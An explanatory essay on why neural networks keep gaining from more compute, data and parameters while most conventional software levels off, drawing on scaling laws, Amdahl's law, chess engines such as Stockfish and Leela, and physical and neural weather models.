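# Why neural networks keep gaining from more compute, data and parameters while conventional software levels off

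## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Most conventional software, meaning programs whose behaviour programmers write out as explicit instructions, needs a certain amount of computing power to do its job and gains little from any more. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), have so far kept improving with more computing power. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces their behaviour by tuning a very large number of adjustable values on examples or by trial and reward. Networks built with more of these values, more examples and more computing time have generally been better at their tasks.

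A payroll program is typical of conventional software. Suppose it takes fifty minutes to calculate a month's wages for a large firm. A machine a hundred times as fast would take thirty seconds and produce the same payslips. The firm may be glad of the shorter wait, but it would have no reason to pay for another hundredfold speedup, which would cut the run to about a third of a second.

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn to predict text. If developers train a new model with a hundred times as much computation, using a bigger network and more text, it predicts better. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) quotes a curve from OpenAI's research on which a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the average prediction error by about a fifth. Whether that reduction is as modest as it sounds depends on which errors it removes.

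### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The output of one layer is the input of the next. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that prompted Branwen's essay, has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2.

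Training starts with the parameters at random values. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The training procedure then computes the loss, a measure of error. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/256 gives a loss of 8 bits. The procedure uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

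Branwen gives rough figures for how a language model's loss, measured in bits per character of English, falls as the model learns. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space turns up every few letters, lowers the loss to around 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it below 3. Near 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People doing the same guessing task get to about 0.7. The later improvements lower the loss only slightly but make a large difference to a reader. For example, always picking the right pronoun for a person, rather than choosing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

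An epoch is one full pass through the training data. GPT-3 trained for only about half an epoch. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine doing a million billion operations a second about ten years. Pretraining is learning to predict a large body of general text, and other kinds of training usually follow it.

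Builders normally freeze a network's parameters when training ends, so a finished network on a faster machine gives the same answers sooner, just as the payroll program does. The gain from extra compute comes mainly from training a new network, though recent models can also use more compute on a single question by reasoning at length before they answer. The separation of training from use is fairly new. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that an AI programmer in 1988 would write a chess search, perhaps tune a few values, and run it. Hardly anyone then expected preparing a program to take millions of times as much computation as running it. People began to expect this in the late 2000s with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

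### The argument in premises

The case for treating the two kinds of program differently runs as follows.

1. A conventional program's code fixes the quality of its output, and faster hardware does not raise it.
2. A neural network's quality depends on quantities that money can buy (parameters, data, compute), and nobody has met a ceiling in the range tried.
3. Over some range, the extra quality is worth more than it costs.

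If all this holds, a firm buys only as much hardware as its payroll software needs, but a firm that builds neural networks keeps buying until the next purchase would bring in less than it costs, or until money, chips or electricity run out.

Neural networks have so far kept improving with scale, but no theorem guarantees that this will continue, and an article at the economics site Econlib in February 2026 points out that no known law of nature requires it to. Researchers summarise the pattern in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas in which loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). OpenAI has released measurements of how well its successive base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict computer code that was kept out of their training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes these measurements as confirmation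 from inside a closed laboratory that the gains have not stopped. However, the models differ in method and choice of data as well as in size, so the measurements cannot separate the gains due to scale from those due to better methods and data.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in "Three Observations" that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains" (Altman, 2025). On a logarithmic scale, if one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, the next takes a hundred times the original amount and the one after that a thousand. If every step were worth the same, a sensible investor would stop early. Altman claims that the value of each further step grows faster than exponentially, and he concludes that investment need not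 stop soon. His conclusion depends entirely on this premise about value, which is much harder to measure than a model's loss, and he runs a company that needs investors to accept it.

Even a firm that accepts all three premises has to consider how much compute it can afford. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes in scale as firmly as anyone in the industry. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic bought computing capacity more cautiously than its competitors because, according to Amodei, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. That reason is financial and doesn't imply that Anthropic had as much compute as it could use.

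### Three readings of "always"

The everyday version of the claim is that a neural network always gets better when its builders add more compute, data and parameters. "Always" can cover three statements: that builders can make the network larger, that its error then falls, and that the improvement is worth the money. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Researchers could build larger neural networks long before doing so helped much. Yudkowsky writes that in the mid-2000s, making a network wider helped little and making it deeper did not work. Researchers kept their networks small mainly because larger ones were no better, and less because they lacked the compute.

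A model's error can also fall without much changing what the model is good for, so predicting one is different from predicting the other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies loved pretraining because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". More data and compute would produce a better model, while research offers no such assurance. But Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he granted that it would make a difference, and he added that the data for pretraining is finite.

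A model can also improve without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of this difference, which a pretraining loss curve would not show, came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal is used to adjust its parameters.

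Taken literally, "always" includes sizes that nobody has tried. Forecasters should be careful about predicting either a ceiling or continued gains at those sizes. Branwen had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that with no visible change in the trend. This is evidence against a ceiling at that point, but it gives little evidence about what will happen over the next thousandfold increase in size.

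### Who put the idea forward

The best-known statement of the claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same sequence repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and it helps for a while. Then the gains level off, and a more general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, the general method was deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially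 for decades. Methods that can use more computation improve as the price drops, while methods that depend on human insight improve only when researchers have new insights.

Amodei had reached a similar view by 2017, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As Amodei recalled in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), it listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that stays useful at any scale, and two techniques for keeping the arithmetic numerically stable. Amodei still holds this view and reports that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains as pretraining. Money for chips is not enough on this list, because somebody also has to find the objective and keep the calculation stable.

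Branwen's essay, written after GPT-3 appeared, goes further than Sutton's. Its strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on varied enough data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. Branwen contrasts this with a weak version, attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, though each part, once invented, improves with scale. Branwen explains that the strong version had seemed implausible because learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists, or the networks might have spent their capacity on surface detail and stopped improving while still performing poorly. Branwen had been a sceptic since 2004, when, the essay says, there were no general algorithms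 "you could just throw compute at".

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, makes the same historical point with an example. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings. The entry that won in 2007 averaged 107 separate models from about half a dozen families. The team did not train one model 107 times the size because, Yudkowsky says, before deep learning there was no "standard way to dump massively more compute into something" and get better results. Averaging many models to cancel their noise was about the best use anyone had for the extra machine time. Support vector machines, a leading method of the period, also stopped benefiting from more compute beyond a point. So neural networks existed well before they could keep improving with more compute, and other ways of learning from data lacked that ability too.

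Yudkowsky then describes deep learning as a paradigm that will take in more and more "without obvious limit (yet)". The "yet" is deliberate, because Yudkowsky was certain that more efficient methods exist and suspected that GPT-type models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Sutton has also become doubtful, for different reasons. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton granted that language models use massive computation, but only "up to the limits of the Internet", and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On that view, a language model is partly a store of human knowledge, and so may be overtaken in the way the bitter lesson describes.

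Sutton's essay also divides methods differently from the three premises. It names search and learning as the methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", and programmers can write search as ordinary instructions. Deep Blue, the machine that won the 1997 chess match, examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it judged them by some 8,000 features, many taken from expert chess knowledge. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen guesses that a purely self-taught program would have lost to it on the hardware of the day, and complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He also observes that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning. Those programs fit the payroll pattern well enough, but Deep Blue does not, since it was a hand-written program that won partly because special chips let it search more positions.

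## Where conventional software stops gaining from hardware, and where it does not

Deep Blue and the payroll program are both conventional software, but only Deep Blue did its job better on a bigger machine. The test is to run an unchanged program on more hardware and see whether its output gets better or only arrives sooner. More hardware only makes the payroll program finish sooner. It reaches saturation, the state in which more of a resource no longer noticeably improves the result, on the first machine that can finish before payday. Most programs in offices, shops and banks are like it, though not all for the same reason.

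### Why extra hardware stops helping

Many programs produce output that is either correct or not, such as a payslip, a bank transfer or the answer to a database query. A faster machine can produce this output sooner, but it cannot make a correct result more correct. It also cannot fix a wrong result, because the fault lies in the code or the data.

Getting the same result faster is useful up to a point. In *Usability Engineering* (1993), Jakob Nielsen gave widely used thresholds for response times. People experience a response within a tenth of a second as immediate, and a delay of up to a second does not interrupt their train of thought. A word processor that displays a letter in fifty milliseconds therefore gains almost nothing from a machine that does it in five. Share trading is an exception, because an order that arrives a few microseconds before a competitor's can get the better price.

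More hardware may not make a program faster, even where speed is worth having. Since the mid-2000s, chip makers have added computing power largely by putting more processors on each chip, and a program benefits only if those processors can share its work. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a 1967 paper by the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl, described this limit. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, which seemed to need to run in sequence. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. If a fifth of the work must run in sequence, the whole job can go at most five times faster, however quickly other processors finish the rest. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

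The paper contains no formula, but engineers now write Amdahl's law as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where S is the speedup, p is the share of the work that processors can divide among themselves, and N is the number of processors. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Teaching material from Saylor Academy uses the example of a program that takes 20 hours on one processor and includes one hour of work that cannot be divided, so that p is 0.95. With ten processors, the other 19 hours shrink to 1.9, and the run takes 2.9 hours. With a hundred it takes an hour and eleven minutes, and with a thousand about an hour and one minute. The last nine hundred processors save ten minutes. No number of them brings the run below one hour, so the program can never go more than 20 times faster.

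Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but someone with a bigger machine may choose a bigger job. Suppose a hundred processors spend an hour on a job, with three minutes of sequential work and 57 minutes of work they share. A single processor would need 3 minutes plus 5,700 minutes, or about 95 hours, so the sequential part barely reduces the speedup. This helps only people who have a use for the bigger job, and a payroll department's job grows only if the company hires more staff.

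Other users want to run bigger jobs, but the work grows too fast for better hardware to help much. For example, a program might find the best selection from a set of items by checking every combination. For n items there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra item doubles the work. A machine that checks a trillion combinations a second gets through 50 items in about 19 minutes. In the same time, a machine twice as fast manages 51, and one a thousand times as fast manages 60. In cases like this, the marginal return (the extra value gained from the last unit of money or compute spent) has collapsed, even though the task ceiling (the best result a task allows) may be a long way off. Programmers usually respond by looking for a cleverer method or by settling for a good answer instead of the best one.

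Companies still buy a lot of hardware for conventional software. A bank that doubles its customers needs roughly twice the servers, and its spending can grow as long as its business does, but the extra servers do not make any customer's account balance more accurate. AI companies buy some chips to serve more users and others to train better models, so a company's total hardware spending does not show whether its software still improves with more hardware.

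### Disk drives, PCs and programmers

Clayton Christensen described the commercial side of saturation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Manufacturers often improve a product faster than their customers' needs grow. Once the product exceeds those needs, customers stop paying for further improvement of the same kind and choose by other criteria, such as convenience or price. His main example was the disk drive. By 1988 the average 5.25-inch drive held nearly 300 percent more than desktop computer buyers needed, while the smaller 3.5-inch drive had just reached the capacity they needed. Computer makers switched to the 3.5-inch drive because it took up less room, even though it cost more per megabyte.

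Personal computers seem to have gone the same way. In 2016 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that people used to replace their PCs about every four years and were now waiting five or six. They may have waited because their old PCs were good enough, or because new ones were no longer much faster. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017), Doug Burger, an engineer at Microsoft, says that general software "has stopped improving at historical rates" while AI has kept advancing rapidly. The article attributes the gap to chips. Gains in general-purpose processors had slowed, while graphics processors, which suit neural network arithmetic, had kept getting faster. That would make the plateau a result of too little better hardware rather than too little use for it. Christensen's disk drives are better evidence of saturation than the PC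 figures, because drive capacity was still growing quickly when buyers stopped paying for more.

If faster machines do not improve a program, its owner can still pay people to write a better one. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why spending more on programmers also brings slow gains. Brooks's law says that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time from the people who train them, and many tasks cannot start until others finish. The number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate also grows as n(n − 1)/2, so ten programmers form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. In a later essay, *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks judged that even with a tenfold faster machine, thinking would remain the main activity of a programmer's day. This is Amdahl's argument applied to programming,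 since thinking is the part of the work that cannot be divided. A firm that has a language model do the programming escapes some of this limit, but then a neural network is doing the part of the work that benefits from compute.

### Wirth's law

Software tends to use up the gains from faster hardware, which looks like evidence against saturation. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, made the complaint famous in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). Wirth's law, which he credited to Martin Reiser, holds that software gets slower more quickly than hardware gets faster. Wirth recalled text editors from around 1970 that fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory. Those of 1995 took a hundred times as much and were no quicker to use.

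Some of the growth came from things people value, such as spelling correction during typing, high-resolution screens and encryption, and some came from inefficiency. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two large tables of numbers with a short program in Python, a language popular for its convenience. The program took about seven hours. After they rewrote it to suit the machine, the same multiplication took less than half a second.

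Cheap hardware saves programmers' time by making this inefficiency tolerable. The Python version takes a few minutes to write, while the fast version takes an expert much longer. The saving is probably large, but it reduces the cost of producing software, whereas the contrast with neural networks concerns the quality of what a program produces. With its instructions unchanged, a word processor from 1995 starts instantly on today's computers but otherwise does what it did in 1995. Somebody had to design and write every feature that later used the extra hardware, at the pace Brooks described. Wirth's law shows that conventional software can consume hardware without limit, but this does not mean the software improves.

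### Programs that give better answers the longer they run

Some conventional programs do keep gaining from more computation. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called them anytime algorithms. They can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer, and the answer improves in some regular way with more time. The paper describes a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, and the time available varies with the traffic on the belt.

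Dean and Boddy described each procedure by a performance profile, a curve showing the value of its answer after a given amount of computation. In a one-shot profile, the answer has no value until a certain moment and a fixed value from then on. A payroll program has this kind of profile. In a profile with diminishing returns, the answer keeps improving, but each second adds less than the one before. Dean and Boddy showed that when several decisions with diminishing returns share one processor, the best schedule gives each slice of time to the decision that will gain the most from it.

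Shlomo Zilberstein developed the idea in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), and distinguished algorithms that can be stopped without warning from those that must know their time budget in advance. The second kind, called contract algorithms, can be made interruptible by running them with a budget of one second, then two, then four, and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before a run ends and the last finished run had about a quarter of the total time, which a machine four times as fast makes up for.

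The simplest anytime algorithm is estimation by random sampling, which banks use to value complicated securities and physicists use to simulate particles. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so four times the computation halves the error and a hundred times the computation adds one correct decimal digit. The estimate keeps improving with more samples and no change to the program, although people soon stop because each further digit takes a hundred times as much computation. The error follows a power law, as the loss of neural networks does, so smooth improvement over a wide range of compute doesn't by itself show that a system is learning.

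### Chess engines

Chess programs, or engines, have been measured for longer than almost any other anytime algorithm. An engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead then means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. The computation needed grows exponentially, as it did for the combinations of items. But in chess, looking one move further ahead improves play a great deal, so adding computing power remains worthwhile for much longer.

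Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means an expected score ten times the opponent's, and a lead of 100 means taking about 64% of the points. *Useful data*, a set of measurements published by the project behind Stockfish, a free engine that has led most rating lists for years, includes a thousand-game match between Stockfish and a copy with eight times as long to think. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew the rest, a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of thinking time. Running Stockfish on eight processors with the ordinary thinking time gained 179 points. The 39-point difference is the strength lost by dividing the search among processors, and it is small compared with the loss Amdahl feared.

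The gain per doubling shrinks as the engine gets stronger. In faster games, with ten seconds a side instead of sixty plus small additions for each move, the same eight processors added 327 points. In a November 2025 post to the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish, repeatedly doubling the number of positions the engine could examine per move. Strength followed a distorted S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flattening towards a limit close to 4,000 points on his scale. Thompson and colleagues give the highest human rating as 2,882, though the scales for people and engines are not exactly comparable.

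Kominek attributes the limit to how short the games are. When two engines each make only about one mistake per thousand moves, they draw almost every game, and an even better engine has few chances to win. If games lasted a million moves, there could be more classes of player above today's best. The limit also depends on the test, and another participant in the discussion puts it at about 4,500. The flattening is partly real, because perfect play exists and engines are approaching it, and partly a result of measuring strength by wins when good players mostly draw.

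Better programming also changes how much a chess engine gains from each doubling of compute. At its steepest, Kominek's curve rises by 100 points per doubling for Stockfish 1.31 and by 229 for Stockfish 11. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran Stockfish 8 with less and less compute and estimated that it would have matched Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Stockfish 8 gained some 550 points on a modern processor with roughly 1,500 times the compute, or about 50 per doubling. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Eight years of hardware progress had provided eight times the compute, which accounts for 30% to 50% of the gain over the period, depending on the rating list. Better programming supplied the rest.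 The tests used only fast games, so the shares could be different at tournament speed.

### Stockfish against a neural engine

Leela Chess Zero allows a direct comparison with a neural network at the same task. It is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and its network learned to judge positions from games it played against itself. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni ran more than 110,000 games with engines on fixed budgets of positions per move. With a budget of one position, which allows no lookahead, Leela played at over 2,200 Elo, strong enough to challenge a human master. With a hundred positions it reached about 3,000, stronger than any human. Up to roughly 10,000 positions it gained more from extra search than Stockfish 13 did, but beyond that its gains also shrank sharply. Comparing the engines at equal numbers of positions favours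 Leela, which takes about a thousand times as long to evaluate each one.

The conventional engine has the advantage on slow machines. Hippke found that Leela reached about 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium processor, but Stockfish 8 needed about half the compute to reach the same strength. Fast graphics processors and long thinking times favour Leela. *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* (2024) reports matches in which the highest-placed Leela network came within 14 points of Stockfish, but with twice the thinking time.

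Leela also levels off when its network stays the same and only the search grows. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, reported on Leela's forum that beyond 400,000 positions per move one network gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling. This was an early test of a single network, but Meloni's later curve has a similar bend. In this respect, a network with frozen parameters is like any other fixed program. To improve it further, Leela's developers can train a bigger or better network, whereas the developers of a conventional engine have to think of better rules.

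Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions in version 12, in 2020, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki they removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16, in June 2023. The Stockfish project credits data from Leela in its announcement. Meloni's tests suggest why the developers switched. At large budgets the old evaluation needed 16 times as many positions to match the new one, though it ran about twice as fast. Because Stockfish now combines hand-written search with learned evaluation, only the results for version 11 and earlier are evidence about purely conventional software. Those results are still good evidence, since Stockfish 8, whose rules were all written by people, gained steadily over three orders of magnitude of compute.

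Chess also shows that a program can keep improving after people stop paying for better hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM was trying to beat Kasparov, and has fallen since. Engines could still gain many hundreds of rating points. But once they could beat the champion, hardly anyone had a reason to buy a supercomputer to run one, and a cheap machine was soon strong enough for any human customer.

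### Weather models

Weather services have never stopped buying more powerful computers. Their programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate, step by step, how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box will change. Smaller boxes capture more of what happens over mountains and coastlines. Halving a box's length, width and height makes eight times as many boxes, and Thompson and colleagues give the same eightfold increase in computation for each doubling of resolution. The time step usually has to shrink too, because otherwise the wind could cross a whole box in a single step. Halving all four therefore takes sixteen times as much computation, which is one reason modellers often leave the vertical layers as they are.

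The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of the grid boxes in its weather model from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Each halving of the width takes eight times the computation, so this change alone takes more than 12,000 times as much. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100. A common goal in the field is a global model with boxes one kilometre wide and more detail in other respects, which would need about 2,000 times the computing power.

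HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) explains that a daily weather forecast has to be ready within two to four hours, so a weather service uses a faster computer to make the forecast more precise rather than to issue it earlier. In Zilberstein's terms, the forecasting program is a contract algorithm with a fixed running time, and faster hardware lets it do more computation in that time. Amdahl's law matters less here because the amount of computation grows with the machine.

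Weather forecasting gains steadily from more computing power, but the gains are small. Thompson and colleagues compared the computing power of the American weather service with the accuracy of its temperature forecasts and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they make the forecast useless, so meteorologists generally put the limit for predicting a particular day's weather at around two weeks, however powerful the computer.

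### Ten times the compute in five fields

Thompson and colleagues made the same comparison in four other fields. For each, they collected records of performance and computing power, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Measure | Change with ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
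| Chess | Elo | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecast | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that find oil | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |

In all five cases, each equal step of improvement required multiplying compute by the same factor. The paper concludes that progress lasted as long as it did because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept making compute cheaper. It predicts that further gains will become hard to afford as Moore's law slows.

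Some of these results come from neural networks rather than conventional software. The Go data include DeepMind's AlphaGo, and the protein data include both versions of its AlphaFold. The protein trend also rests on only five points. The study set out to cover four oil companies but kept only BP, because two had too little data and another's figures looked unreliable. The BP estimate is also doubtful. According to the study, the success rate for finding oil with a given amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points each year. BP's compute grew by about 70% a year, which would add only about ten points a year if each tenfold increase added 43, as the study estimates. A gain of 43 points also could not happen more than twice, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

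Chess and weather forecasting are the solid cases, but hardware and programming improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to compute picks up the effect of both. The study argues that compute causes the improvement, because weather services test whether a longer run gives a better forecast before buying the machine for it, and because companies would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on something that did not work. This establishes that compute helps, but not how much. In Hippke's experiments, which changed the hardware and the program separately, hardware accounted for at most half of the improvement in chess over eight years, well below the 88% in the table. The study partly acknowledges the problem when it describes the contribution of compute as implicitly including the changes in algorithms needed to use it. In weather forecasting, satellites and better methods of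 feeding observations into the models also arrived over the same period.

With that caution, the paper's power law for three-day forecasts implies that a hundred times the compute lowers the error by about 15%. On the curve that Branwen quoted for language models, the same increase lowers the loss by about 20%. The two errors measure different things, and the weather figure includes better programming. Still, these numbers don't suggest that neural networks gain much more from extra compute than a good physical simulation does, so some other difference must set them apart.

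### Neural weather models

Since 2022, neural networks have entered weather forecasting. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) presented GraphCast, a network that Google DeepMind trained on 39 years of past weather. It contains no equations of atmospheric physics. Given the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, it predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further. It was more accurate than the European Centre's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while a physical model needs about an hour on a supercomputer. In February 2025 the European Centre put its own neural model into daily operation alongside the physical one. It reported that the neural model was up to 20% more accurate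 on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

GraphCast's training took about four weeks on 32 chips, but it only has to be done once to serve every later forecast. GraphCast beat a physical model that used a finer grid, with boxes 9 kilometres wide against GraphCast's roughly 28. Decades of investment in resolution had made the physical model more accurate, but GraphCast surpassed it by learning from the record of past weather.

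GraphCast still depends on the kind of physical model it outperformed, however. Its 39 years of training data came from a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made by combining observations with its physical model, and GraphCast needs the same kind of system to supply its starting conditions. Networks trained to minimise average error also tend to produce smooth forecasts, which score well overall but understate the most violent storms. The compute used to run physical models therefore remains useful, partly because it produces data for training networks.

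The physical weather model and the old Stockfish are the best counterexamples to the claim that conventional software levels off, since both kept gaining over many orders of magnitude of compute. But each improved at only one task, and within a model that people had written. More compute lets a weather program divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes, but its crude formula for how clouds form stays the same until a scientist replaces it. More compute let Stockfish 8 search further ahead, but it still evaluated positions by rules its programmers had written, and it could not have learned Go on any machine. When developers train a larger network on more data, the extra compute goes into learning the model itself, including the parts that correspond to the cloud formula and the chess rules. They can also use much the same training procedure for chess, weather and text.

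## What allows a neural network to be enlarged

Developers can enlarge a neural network by changing a few numbers in the code that defines it. *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contrasts building a neural network with ordinary programming, in which a programmer specifies one program line by line. Someone who builds a neural network states a goal, such as labelling a set of images correctly, and writes a rough skeleton that leaves millions of parameters unset. The training procedure then searches the programs that fit the skeleton for one that meets the goal. A bigger skeleton allows more possible programs, and the training procedure sets the extra parameters, so nobody has to write them by hand.

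Karpathy imagines a customer who wants a program to run twice as fast and will accept slightly worse results. For a large hand-written program, that usually means a difficult redesign, but the developers of an image network can remove half its channels (the features each layer computes side by side) and retrain it. With more data or compute, they can improve the network "just by adding more channels and retraining". This was broadly true of networks in 2017, but not of most networks twenty years earlier.

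### Counting the parameters of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that all have the same structure and differ only in the values of their parameters. Its width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token on the way through. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part uses four tables of parameters, each with width × width entries. The feed-forward part usually makes the representation four times as wide and then narrows it again, which takes two tables of 4 × width² entries. That adds up to 12 × width² for each layer, so

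parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates a transformer's parameter count as 12 × layers × width², leaving out the tables that convert tokens into numbers. With 12 layers of width 768, the formula gives about 85 million parameters. With 96 layers of width 12,288, it gives about 174 billion. The second shape is that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

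Changing those two numbers makes the network 2,048 times as large and leaves the rest of the code nearly the same. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token, so training the larger network on the same text takes 2,048 times as much compute. At two bytes per parameter, the larger network takes up about 350 gigabytes. No single chip had that much memory when GPT-3 appeared, so engineers had to divide the network among many chips and coordinate them. This is hard work, but nobody has to decide what the extra parameters should do, whereas the programmers of Stockfish 8 had to write every rule.

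Developers don't need to find exactly the right shape either. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600, which has roughly the same number of parameters. The two networks' losses were within 3% of each other. Only extreme shapes, such as networks with fewer than two layers, clearly departed from the trend.

### Why capacity is not enough

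A larger network can represent every function that a smaller one of the same design can, and more. Training could reproduce the smaller network by setting the extra units' parameters to zero, or by making each extra layer pass on its input unchanged. The lowest achievable error on the training data therefore cannot rise as the network grows.

However, this only means that good parameter values exist, and training may not find them. The network may also fail to generalise, meaning that it fits the training data but works badly on new examples.

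In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) generated data from a network with random parameters and ten hidden units (the units between input and output), then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to imitate it. All the new networks could in principle have reached zero error, but none did within 500,000 updates. With 2,000 training examples, the networks with 40 hidden units did best on average, on both the training data and new data. Lawrence and colleagues expected this advantage to disappear if someone could train the smaller networks perfectly. In this experiment, size seems to have helped mainly by making good parameter values easier to find.

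### When extra compute had nowhere to go

In the late 1980s, researchers could train networks only about three layers deep, as Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The main obstacle was the vanishing gradient. To work out how a parameter in the first layer affects the loss, the training procedure multiplies one factor for every later layer. Many early networks passed each sum through an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the parameters are around 1 in size, ten such layers shrink the product to less than a millionth. The first layers then hardly change during training, and the later layers have to work with nearly random inputs. Larger parameters can instead make the product far too large, because fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. Both problems get worse with every added layer.

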